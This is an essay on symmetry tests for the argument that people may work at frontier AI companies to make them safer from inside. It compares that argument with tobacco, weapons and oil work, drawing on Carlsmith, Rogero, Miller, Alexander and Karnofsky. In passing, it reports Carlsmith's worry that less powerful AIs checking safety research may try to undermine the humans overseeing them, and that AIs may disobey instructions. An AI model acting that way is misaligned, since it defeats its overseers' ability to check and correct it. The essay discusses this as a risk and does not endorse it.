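# Symmetry tests: judging one's own "I will make it safer from inside" as if a rival lab, a weapons firm or a tobacco company had said it

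## What a symmetry test is and which argument it tests

A symmetry test is a way to check one's own moral reasoning by keeping an argument fixed, changing who makes it, and seeing whether one's verdict changes. Most people run a rough version whenever they wonder how they would have reacted if the other party had done the same thing. This is useful because people judge their own side more leniently. *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants in experiments by Robertson and colleagues (2024) generally saw members of their own group as having acted more fairly than outsiders.

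Some people who work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems of their day, believe that the technology could do enormous damage, including causing human extinction. They still take the jobs, and they usually explain that they will make the technology safer from inside. The safer-from-inside argument is that one may work on a dangerous product because one's presence makes it less dangerous than it would otherwise be. A researcher at a rival AI company, a missile engineer or a chemist at a cigarette firm can use exactly the same words. Would someone who accepts the argument from herself accept it from them?

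### The argument in full

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will make the product whether or not I help.
2. If I turn the job down, it will go to someone less careful.
3. My presence will reduce the harm the product does.
4. That reduction is larger than the harm my own work adds.
5. So I may take the job.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives a candid first-hand version of the argument. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was leaving a large grantmaking organisation to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that AI's benefits do not justify anyone building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) given what we know now. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to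 premise 1, the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that bad justifications of this form are easy to produce, and gives the example of someone who reasons that others will build it and wants to be part of the action, which uses premise 1 but skips the other three.

A company can make the same argument with "we" in place of "I", ending in "so we may build it". The most compact version is in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. It describes the company's decision to develop a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the argument goes, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. As premise 4 requires, Carlsmith weighs the good a frontier company is well placed to do, such as studying alarming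 behaviour in advanced models, sharing the evidence and pushing for good regulation, against the company's part in speeding up the race. He concludes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is wary of counting on good actions that would require large sacrifices from the company.

The worker's version of the argument can be sound when the company's is not, and vice versa. Carlsmith holds that a particular job can be right even at an institution that does more harm than good overall, provided that the person's presence there does good. Conversely, if a company really is more careful than its rivals and attracts careful applicants, its own argument looks stronger, but an applicant's claim that a careless person would otherwise take the job looks weaker, because the next candidate is probably careful too.

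### Replaceability

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on replaceability, the claim that if one person refuses the work, someone else will do it. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, replaceability is a matter of degree. It is how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. The usual example is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have performed many of them, so her real contribution is smaller than a hundred lives.

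The same reasoning seems to show that taking a harmful job does no harm. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours sometimes used it as a partial defence of taking such jobs, and later apologised for presenting it too simply. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the correction: replaceability shows that one's true impact is less than it appears, but not how much less, and a large harm can still be large when halved. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who got the offer was also the top candidate, perhaps by a wide margin, so a substitute may do the harmful work less well.

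Whether an applicant reduces harm by taking a job can depend on how likely the company is to fill it without her. Suppose a product will do 100 units of harm if the job stays unfilled. A careless hire would speed up the work and raise the harm to 110. A careful applicant would also speed it up, adding 9 units, but she would catch problems worth 5, for a total of 104. That is 6 units less than with the careless hire, but 4 more than with nobody in the job. If *p* is the probability that the company hires the careless person when she declines, the expected harm without her is 100 + 10*p*, so her taking the job reduces expected harm only if *p* is above 0.4. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives a reason to think *p* is sometimes close to zero: many firms have no fixed number of places and hire every qualified person they can find, so an applicant who stays away doesn't free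 a place for someone else.

The argument also applies the idea of replaceability unevenly. The speaker claims that others would have done the harmful part of her work anyway, but that nobody else would have done the good part. This can be true of someone whose only rare quality is caution. But as 80,000 Hours points out, people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. A gifted engineer also improves the dangerous product as well as its safeguards. Premise 4 has to overcome the default Carlsmith states, that to a first approximation a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing.

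Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also needs the moral principle that taking part in harm is permissible whenever doing so reduces the total harm. Many people reject that principle. 80,000 Hours observes that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Carlsmith likewise holds that a favourable balance of consequences does not settle whether working at a harmful institution is permissible.

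### Running the test

The symmetry test turns these doubts into a procedure that a person can apply to her own case:

1. Write the argument down in full, premises included.
2. Swap the speaker: put the same words in the mouth of somebody else.
3. Record the verdict before looking for reasons to change it.
4. If the verdict changed, name the difference between the two cases that changed it.
5. Restate that difference as a general rule, with no names in it.
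6. Apply the rule to further cases, one's own among them.

A safety researcher might accept the argument for herself but reject it when she imagines hearing it from her counterpart at a competitor. She might explain that her own company takes safety seriously. Without the names, her explanation becomes the rule that a person may work on a dangerous product if the employer takes safety seriously. She then has to apply that rule to a missile manufacturer with an exemplary safety department and to a cigarette firm with a large laboratory working on less harmful cigarettes. If she objects in either case, the rule was not her real reason, or not all of it. She could tighten it, for example by requiring that the employer has given up substantial revenue for safety. The tighter rule excludes the cigarette firm more convincingly, but her own company has to meet it too.

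A relevant difference is a difference between two cases that justifies judging them differently. Special pleading is exempting one's own case from a rule one applies to others, without a relevant difference. The two can feel identical to the person making the argument, since a special pleader can always point to some difference, and philosophers disagree about which differences count. In many ordinary cases, writing the difference down as a rule without names makes it possible to tell them apart. The Motte's *Book Review*, a reader's response to a popular book on reasoning, contains an example. Julia Galef, who wrote the book, had argued that anyone who would forgive adultery more readily in a Democrat than in a Republican has a double standard. The reviewer replied that it is fair to be harder on politicians who preach family values, and that those politicians tend to be Republicans. Without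 names, the rule is to judge people more harshly for breaking standards they urge on others. It can be tested on a Democrat who campaigns on family values and then has an affair. If the reviewer is equally hard on him, hypocrisy was the relevant difference; otherwise, the reviewer was judging by party loyalty.

Someone who finishes the procedure can be consistent in three ways. She can accept the argument from both speakers, which means granting the competitor or the cigarette chemist the same clear conscience she grants herself. She can reject it from both, and then she must either leave or stay for reasons she states openly, such as the salary or interesting work. Or she can accept it from one speaker and reject it from the other, if she justifies the difference with a rule that also holds in the further cases. Without such a rule, treating the speakers differently is special pleading.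 Consistency doesn't show that the premises are true, since a person can accept a bad argument from everyone.

Carlsmith says he knows several safety-minded people at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there. In effect, he has applied the test to rival employers and accepted the result. Yet he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors himself, because he thinks better of Anthropic's attitude to safety and finds its values closer to his own. The reason about safety is easy to turn into a general rule about employers, but the one about values is harder, because nearly everyone can say it of the place where they chose to work.

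### Two kinds of swap

The choice of speaker determines which premises the test challenges. Suppose an AI researcher says of her own job, "Somebody is going to build this whatever I do, and I'd rather the person at this desk were someone who worries about it." Then suppose the same sentence comes from a researcher at a competing AI company, then from an engineer who designs missile guidance, and then from a chemist who blends tobacco for cigarettes.

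The competitor's researcher is a rival swap, which keeps the product and changes the people. The technology is still as dangerous, as useful and as likely to arrive without this person's help. So a listener who accepts the argument from the first researcher but not the second must be relying on a belief about the people rather than about AI. She may think the second researcher is less sincere or less able, or that his managers will ignore him. Such beliefs may be well founded, but they need evidence about those people, and any company in the field can say "we are the careful ones". *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which often covers AI, sets out the familiar case for letting "the good people" keep their lead over "the bad people", and notes that those who make the case usually mean themselves by "the good people".

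The missile engineer and the cigarette chemist are industry swaps, which change the product. Here the listener should hold the people as steady as she can, and imagine the chemist as every bit as sincere and worried as the AI researcher. This takes some effort. The cigarette chemist who comes to mind unbidden is a cynic, and a listener who pictures him has changed the person and the product together, so she can no longer tell which of the two moved her verdict. With a sincere chemist in place, whatever still separates him from the AI researcher has to be a claim about what they make. Perhaps careful work can remove most of the danger from one product and hardly any from the other, or perhaps one offers benefits large enough to set against the harm. (The same blog post runs a looser industry swap on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by imagining its safety promises as a climate pledge from ExxonMobil.)

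The missile engineer is a useful case for a different reason from the chemist, because many people think some weapons work is legitimate. A listener who accepts the sentence from him may be relying on a belief about national defence, which needs further argument before it applies to AI. A listener who grants him every premise, including that his replacement would be careless and that his staying reduces harm overall, and still thinks he should resign, learns that she rejects the principle linking premise 4 to the conclusion. Better evidence about AI will then not justify her own job, because her objection doesn't depend on the evidence.

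Someone who runs only one of the swaps can therefore miss half of her assumptions. An AI researcher who accepts the argument from every competing lab has shown that she does not think her own lab's staff are special, but she may still be assuming, without noticing, that AI is special.

### Galef's two tests

The best-known popular forms of the symmetry test come from Julia Galef, host of a podcast on reasoning and co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) contrasts the soldier, who reasons to defend a position, with the scout, who reasons to find out what is true. It offers several thought experiments for noticing when one is reasoning like a soldier, and two apply directly to the safer-from-inside argument.

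The double standard test checks whether people judge others' behaviour by a standard they would not apply to themselves. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* repeats Galef's example of a Democrat commenting in 2009 on his party's plan to abolish the filibuster, the US Senate practice that lets a minority hold up a vote. He swapped the parties by imagining hearing that George W. Bush had used a similar tactic to pass a war budget, and admitted that he would not have liked it one bit.

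The selective skeptic test is to consider how credible a piece of evidence would seem if it supported the other side. Galef came across a study claiming that the soldier's mindset makes people more successful, checked its methods and found plenty of flaws. She then imagined that the study had reported the opposite, and realised that she would have welcomed it into her book. She went back over the studies she had planned to cite and dropped most of them. Mike Smith, in Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023), regards this as a variation on the double standard test. That seems right, but the two tests apply to different parts of the argument. The double standard test applies to the conclusion, that this person may take this job, while the selective skeptic test applies to premise 3, that her presence reduces harm, and to the stories people tell to support it. An employee who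 hears that her company's safety team got a product launch delayed may count that as proof that insiders matter. To apply the test, she can ask herself whether she would draw the same lesson from an equivalent story told by a tobacco company's research director.

She might reasonably say no. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Galef adds that people should believe evidence for plausible things more readily than evidence for implausible ones: a friend who reports a coyote in the California hills deserves more belief than one who reports a polar bear. If the employee has independent grounds for thinking that her company listens to its safety team, she should give a story to that effect more credit than the tobacco director's. Working there and seeing her colleagues up close doesn't count as independent grounds, because the chemist has also spent years among his.

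Galef herself warns, according to the Motte review, that thought experiments cannot show what is true or fair. Smith adds a practical difficulty with the example of a child who has hit another child and whose parent asks whether he would mind being hit the same way. The child may say he would be fine with it, which is consistent, but he has not imagined the blow. An AI researcher who says that of course she would accept the argument from a cigarette chemist may not have imagined hearing it from one. Experiments in which people judge their own arguments without recognising them are one way to find out how often this happens.

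## The case that the argument fails the test

Critics of the safer-from-inside argument think people who accept it from an AI company would laugh at it from an industry they already distrusted. Some critics are talking about the companies, and others about the people who work there.

### An oil company's climate statement

In 2023 OpenAI published a statement about how it planned to handle the arrival of human-level AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responded by imagining a statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. In his example, the company calls preventing climate change its core value and has listened at length to the leading environmental activists. It firmly commits to doing everything they recommend, but only in the future, "when climate change starts to be a real threat".

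An environmentalist who reads this is pleased at first. Then she wonders whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which warming becomes a threat, and whether we are sure we haven't passed it. Will the company keep pumping oil until then? It doesn't seem to regret the decades it has already spent doing so. She can't see why a company would have nothing to regret and no reason to stop now, yet be determined to behave very well at some indefinite later date. Perhaps it is lying. But even if it is honest, its profits may bias it towards waiting for a kind of final proof of a crisis that will never come.

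That last doubt would remain even if every executive at ExxonMobil were sincere, because a sincere company can miss a problem as easily as a cynical one when noticing it would cost it money.

Alexander has the same doubts about OpenAI's statement, which neither apologised for the company's past conduct nor announced any change in its present conduct. But he finds the promise more believable from OpenAI than from ExxonMobil, because there are real arguments for an AI company to move fast now and become careful later. He also grants OpenAI's defenders that warming does more harm with every half degree, while AI may become dangerous only past some point. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, hurt nobody, and in early 2023 Alexander expected that its successor GPT-4 probably wouldn't either. The defenders can therefore argue for building amusing chatbots now and worrying later.

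### What a harmless product can cost

Critics answer that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the time left for safety research. Alexander illustrates this with Metaculus, a forecasting site. In 2022 its users expected superintelligence around 2043, which gave researchers about twenty years to learn how to control it. After OpenAI's advances, the forecast moved to 2031, which left eight years. (He suspects the forecasters overreacted.) In the matching story about oil, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready by 2045, but then ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031. The environmentalists would be furious, however nice the company's statement was.

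The point applies to individual employees too, because taking time from outside researchers adds to the harm that an employee's good work must outweigh under premise 4. Suppose 300 people outside the companies are studying how to control superintelligence, and one engineer makes it arrive a week sooner. They lose 300 weeks, or nearly six years of one person's work, even though nothing she built has hurt anybody. Her safety work must contribute more than that for her to do more good than harm.

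The calculation gives a different result if a week of research later is worth much more than a week now, and OpenAI's defenders can argue that it is. OpenAI said that people adapt better to a gradual transition, with real systems to learn from. Alexander objects that, taken literally, this would mean releasing one system, waiting until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

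He then guesses at stronger arguments on the company's behalf. Researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so a careful company with a two-year lead should keep it and use it just before the dangerous systems arrive. Fast research now uses up the easy improvements, so later progress depends on building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. A frightening but limited accident would do more good five years before the real danger than five months before it, because governments and companies would have time to respond.

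All three arguments trade time now for better time later, and Alexander doubts that the trade works. Earlier leads had not lasted, since at least three other companies had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI's. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, told him that existing systems already kept them busy. The plan also requires companies that are racing today to act responsibly when the stakes are highest and to spend their lead on safety instead of lucrative products, which raises the environmentalist's doubt again.

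Yet he would rather thank OpenAI for the statement and hold it to its word than reject it, and he looks for commitments specific enough to check. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to human-level AI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter leaves open who decides what the chance is and which rivals count as careful. If those details were settled, he thinks, the promise would be a little strange but no longer meaningless, like a legally binding promise from ExxonMobil to change its ways when warming passes 1.5 degrees.

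### The answer that is always no

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, posted on the EA Forum in June 2025, Joe Rogero writes that several promising software engineers have asked him whether they should work at a frontier AI company, and that he always says no. He argues that these companies differ in how much they care about safety, but that they all speed up the technology and none is on track to control what it is building. He therefore gives the same answer to people considering Anthropic as to those considering a rival.

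Rogero breaks the thought "better me than someone else" into three assumptions. The first is that the applicant is no better an engineer than whoever would otherwise get the job, since otherwise she will speed things up. Rogero says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. The second is that her safety work will still make a real difference. He points out that safety techniques often improve the product. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, was a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. The third is that she could do nothing more useful elsewhere. He calls this assumption an unforced error, since many policymakers are privately worried and the American public largely supports regulation.

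The third assumption exposes a gap in the safer-from-inside argument. Its premises compare taking the job with turning it down, but they leave out what the applicant would do if she declined. She might reduce harm slightly from inside but pass up a chance to reduce it much more from outside.

Rogero also considers people who join so that they can raise the alarm at the critical moment. He sympathises, but he expects companies to restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. She also needs evidence that outsiders will recognise as decisive. Because there may never be one clear tipping point, she can end up waiting for proof that doesn't arrive, as the oil company does.

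Rogero's case is weaker where it relies on confident predictions. He thinks a newcomer has almost no chance of slowing a company down from inside, and he cites the safety-minded people who left OpenAI. Their departures are evidence about one company, and don't show how much harm those people prevented before they left. Rogero himself works on communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and MIRI is among the employers he recommends instead. Another commenter suggested that employees believe their companies can solve the safety problem because the belief lets them enjoy well-paid, high-status jobs. Someone replied that he had heard the same said of safety researchers at nonprofits, and found it unconvincing in both cases.

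### Tobacco workers and AI workers

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extends the criticism from the job to the person doing it. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urged people to say plainly what they believe about the danger. Miller replied on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, that this was not enough. In his comment, which opens *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, he wrote that if the companies really are gambling with everyone's children, it is hypocritical not to condemn the people who work there, including safety staff. He would offer them a way back if they left and told the public what they had seen.

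Drake Thomas, who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic, objected to calling such people evil. He said most of them fall somewhere between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying hard to improve the world. In his view, working at an AI company takes less of a character failure than working at a tobacco company, even though it can have much worse effects.

Miller called this special pleading. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, he wrote, while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. AI workers think better of themselves than of tobacco workers because decades of campaigning have stigmatised tobacco, while AI has faced nothing comparable. They also can't offer the usual excuse that they didn't know, because most have heard the arguments and their own chief executives have acknowledged the risk.

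Miller's figure for tobacco is a little high. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) gives more than 7 million deaths a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. This correction doesn't affect his argument. The larger problem is that he compares deaths that tobacco causes every year with deaths that AI might cause once. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so anyone who puts the risk at 1% or more will agree with Miller about the industries as a whole, though not necessarily about what any single employee adds.

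Thomas agrees that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than one at a tobacco company, and that someone with Miller's beliefs who took it would show worse character than a tobacco worker. But most people who take these jobs don't hold those beliefs. Thomas thinks that hearing the arguments and not engaging with them seriously reflects badly on someone's character, but that most people would do the same by default. He compares AI workers to people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, who in his view were not unusually evil, whatever communism led to.

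### Borrowing tobacco's bad name

If stigma explains why tobacco work looks worse than AI work, it also affects what an industry swap measures. Some critics use that stigma deliberately. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how large technology companies fund academic research with how cigarette companies once did. It asks the reader to imagine a large health-policy conference on the effects of smoking, where tobacco companies pay for the event and for many of the speakers. It then replaces "health policy" with "machine learning" and "Big Tobacco" with "Big Tech", and says the result describes the field as it is.

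Abdalla and Abdalla used the tobacco comparison to provoke a gut reaction in readers. Academics who saw early drafts were defensive, and many believed that peer review protected them from their funders' influence. Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medical researchers also had peer review and did not regard it as a solution to tobacco money. They found that readers engaged more critically once tobacco had come up. They also noted that in 2017 Google had questioned a campaign group's research because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group. Google was applying the principle that a company's money casts doubt on research that serves its interests, and that principle also applies to Google's own grants.

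A study examined technology company funding among computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding could be established, 19 (58 per cent) had received money directly from large technology companies. Including student funding and past employment raised the count to 32. The sample is small, and direct funding was unknown for another 16 people who had published on the subject. If none of them had taken such money, the share with direct funding would fall from 58 to 39 per cent.

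The study shows how much the choice of comparison can affect people's judgment, but it deals with grants, so it doesn't show that an employee's safer-from-inside argument is false. A reader who recoils at the word "tobacco" may have seen a conflict of interest she had overlooked, or she may only be reacting to tobacco's reputation. One check is to imagine a tobacco company making the argument in 1954, before most of the stigma existed. That year cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers that called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". A reader who would have found that reassuring then should be more cautious about similar language now.

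Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm they do is harder to trace than a death from smoking. Litigation also produced documents showing what the tobacco companies intended, and no comparable documents existed for technology companies. So they don't claim that technology companies set out to corrupt research. They say that most of the researchers mean well, but they think the arrangement is wrong whatever the intentions of the people in it.

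### Wrong acts and culpable people

That is a different charge from Miller's. An act is wrong if a person ought not to do it. She is culpable if she deserves blame for doing it, which depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and what pressure she was under. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle has done something she ought not to have done, but she doesn't deserve blame. Someone who takes a job for the money, expecting it to do damage, deserves some blame even if by luck it does good.

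Alexander and Rogero mostly make the first charge. Rogero calls joining one of the gravest mistakes a person can make, and well-meaning people can make mistakes. Miller makes both charges and adds a claim about character. Some participants replying to *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* resisted that claim. One would tell a researcher that his work was evil, but not that he was evil. Another distinguished a person who has done evil from an evil person, who would do harm in almost any setting. Miller answered that the wrong is personal because the companies pay people enough to ignore their own qualms.

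Thomas's defence, stated without names, is the rule that people are less to blame for harm they don't expect. The rule is fair, and it still holds when the industry changes. A cigarette chemist in 1950 who sincerely thought smoking was safe gets the same leniency as an engineer who sincerely thinks AI is safe. But the rule doesn't cover someone who makes the safer-from-inside argument, because she already believes the product is dangerous. Her defence rests on her belief that her presence helps. That belief is convenient for her, and the defence is only as good as the care she took in forming it.

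Another participant in the exchange with Thomas objected that most people don't commit the failure he called ordinary, because most people don't work at AI companies. The objector argued that someone clever enough to see where power lies, and ambitious enough to seek it, has a responsibility to use it well. The objector also gave legal examples, such as a manufacturer who is liable for a faulty product despite following every safety procedure. Those examples support a duty to repair the damage more than they support blame. The point about power is stronger, and it applies equally to a weapons designer or a tobacco executive. Thomas accepted that many AI workers could reasonably be accused of something like negligence or wilful ignorance.

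He had also said that he thought his work at Anthropic reduced the risk of extinction on balance, with about a 25 per cent chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful, and that the same work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. He still needs a rule that justifies judging the same work differently at a rival. The 25 per cent estimate is more useful to a critic. If the chance of immense harm is one in four, the good his work does in the other three cases has to be at least a third as large as that harm for the job to break even.

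## The case that AI work differs from tobacco and weapons

Some people accept the symmetry test and think that AI work passes it. They would reject the same argument from a cigarette chemist because they think its premises are true of AI but mostly false of cigarettes. They might say that the world would lose nothing it needed if every cautious chemist left the cigarette business, whereas AI would still arrive, and be more dangerous, if every cautious researcher left the field. People can hold this view without believing that AI work is safe or that AI companies are admirable, and Joe Carlsmith doesn't believe either of those things.

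### Joining a company that might cause extinction

Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, shortly before he started the job. He puts the risk from AI in double digits and denies that AI's direct benefits currently justify building superintelligence. He also writes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of the companies now trying to build superintelligence do so.

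He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. He spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising one he could find, and the work made him more pessimistic. The plan relies on two hopes. One is that we get lucky and controlling superintelligence doesn't require rapid scientific advances. The other is that less powerful AIs will make those advances for us. But people will have little experience with these AIs and will struggle to check their work, and the AIs may be trying to undermine them.

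His one remaining justification is that somebody else may build superintelligence anyway. It would no longer apply under an enforced global agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until we know far better how to do so safely. He supports such an agreement, but none exists, and he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone in the meantime.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* then defends the company and the job. Carlsmith says he feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since some might be doing more useful safety work at nonprofits, in government or at other AI companies.

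Carlsmith's defence of the job doesn't depend on his defence of the company. He grants in a footnote that a new employee strengthens the institution by default, but her own work can do enough good to outweigh this. Suppose a company makes the world 100 units worse and a typical new employee increases its effect by 1 per cent, adding 1 unit of harm. A safety researcher who adds the same harm but whose findings prevent 3 units does 2 units of good overall, even though the company is still very harmful. Carlsmith says such cases need checking one by one, with allowance for bias.

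The principle that a good job can exist inside a harmful institution applies to any industry. Anyone who accepts it for AI work must also accept it from a tobacco employee whose own work prevents more deaths than it causes. The industries can then differ only in how many such jobs they offer and how much good those jobs do.

One objection Carlsmith raises to his own work on the document that guides Claude's behaviour is that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their instructions. On this view, it is easy to tell an AI not to take over the world but hard to get it to obey. He gives this some weight, but thinks an AI could also do catastrophic harm by following badly chosen instructions, as King Midas was ruined by getting exactly what he wished for. The line between obeying and disobeying can also be blurred, and the document's contents could affect how easily people misuse AI to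 gain power. He isn't sure that taking the job is right, largely because he might do more good elsewhere.

Some people who want governments to restrain AI development think it is best to push for restraint from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith answers that restraint mainly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so someone has to do that work. He adds that a company can promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

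Carlsmith admits that joining Anthropic has several drawbacks. The company already employs so many safety-minded people that they may start to think alike, and he is adding one more. He needs its approval to publish about his work there, though he may otherwise write freely about AI. His colleagues may also change his views for bad reasons. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking company shares, which could lose a lot of value if he ever advised against training or releasing a model. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider as he learned more.

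### Readers who drew the opposite conclusion

Greg Colbourn, commenting on the EA Forum copy of the post, quoted it at length to argue that it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. He thought Carlsmith's replies were much weaker than the objections they answered, and that Carlsmith knew deep down that the job was unconscionable. He would have preferred Carlsmith to work for an international treaty, as a lobbyist or diplomat. Richard Y Chappell replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and replies differently, and that he was inclined to agree with Carlsmith. A reader on LessWrong said that the bolded passages gave a very different impression from the rest of the post.

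Carlsmith's beliefs don't contradict his choice. A doctor can think that a war should never have started and still serve as an army medic, since the war will continue without her. But she also sends soldiers back to the fighting, and she might do more good by campaigning for peace at home. Colbourn's criticism is strongest on whether Carlsmith could do more good elsewhere, because Carlsmith's post deliberately omits the details of how he compared Anthropic with his other options.

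Carlsmith writes that there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and that he wishes he were more confident that it would. Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, which the post also leaves open. A colleague of Carlsmith's had already given his own answer to a similar question.

### Developers who don't want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Carlsmith left, and joined Anthropic in early 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he says that critics who think his job is inherently unethical have misunderstood the race. He says they imagine that every company would prefer to go slowly but goes fast for fear of being beaten. He would agree with them if that were true, because racing would then be like littering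 in a park that everyone wants clean, where each person who litters is part of the problem.

Karnofsky thinks that AI is different because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. Others may be content with a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world if it comes with a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. He compares competing with such developers to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which doesn't break faith with the tigers. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects that its competitors would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily.

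Karnofsky also expects that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, mostly because fewer people would be working on it. He expects the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks that concerned people staying away would leave the world worse off overall.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the critics' picture might have been accurate in 2019, when there were only a couple of leading companies and their leaders seemed more worried, so one company's caution might have spread. Karnofsky accepted that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed things more, but he thought the effect would still have been moderate and that people would have done little with the extra time. Wiblin also suggested that company leaders might be more frightened than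 they admitted. Karnofsky said he was fairly well placed to know what the main figures said in private, and would be embarrassed if they all secretly wanted to slow down. He would be very surprised if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he is "not exactly a neutral party". He doesn't think everyone concerned about AI should work at Anthropic. He joined partly because nobody would have seen him as independent even at a nonprofit, and independence is a nonprofit's main advantage.

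### What a company can do at the frontier

A cigarette company could also say that its competitors won't stop selling. Karnofsky therefore needs a reason to think that careful people do more good by joining the race than by staying out of it. He gives three ways in which a leading AI company can reduce risk:

- It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy.
- It can attract good staff by acting responsibly, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same.
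- It can study how its own powerful models behave and tell the world what it finds.

He cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example of a cheap measure. They make it much harder to trick a model into giving answers its maker has forbidden. Such measures take a lot of work to develop, but he hopes they will then cost little to use. He compares them to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

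When Wiblin asked why anyone should focus on companies instead of government, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's experience with farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity, and he estimated that about half the promises, perhaps more, had been kept. He thinks AI companies could adopt many cheap safety measures in the same way. This would reduce the risk, but he still thinks getting it really low will require government policy.

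Competition may keep AI companies from taking even those safety measures that require few resources. Wiblin suggested that within a couple of years Anthropic might have to devote nearly everything to keeping up, and Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". His main hope was that many of the best researchers want to work somewhere that takes safety seriously, which would give a responsible company an advantage it could use to improve safety.

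Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said that no particular level of AI ability would decide whether he would stop. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he only suspected that it might want to, he would ask what stopping would achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. His belief that other developers won't slow down is a reason to join the race now, and in an uncertain case it would also be a reason not to leave it later.

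### Why environmentalists don't join oil companies

In 2022, the year before he wrote his imaginary ExxonMobil statement, Scott Alexander asked why people who feared AI got along so well with the companies building it. He imagined a similar "fossil fuel community", in which oil executives and Greenpeace activists went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. People worried about AI safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the equivalent sounds absurd for fossil fuels.

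Alexander thought there were good reasons to cooperate with AI companies. A campaign to shame them would most affect those that already listened to safety researchers, and if those companies slowed down, less careful developers would take the lead. Using invented dates, he asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He acknowledged that the choice might look different if the delay were thirty years instead of four, because researchers might use the time to transform the field. A critic who accepts that OpenAI is more careful than Facebook can therefore still favour the campaign if she expects it to gain enough time.

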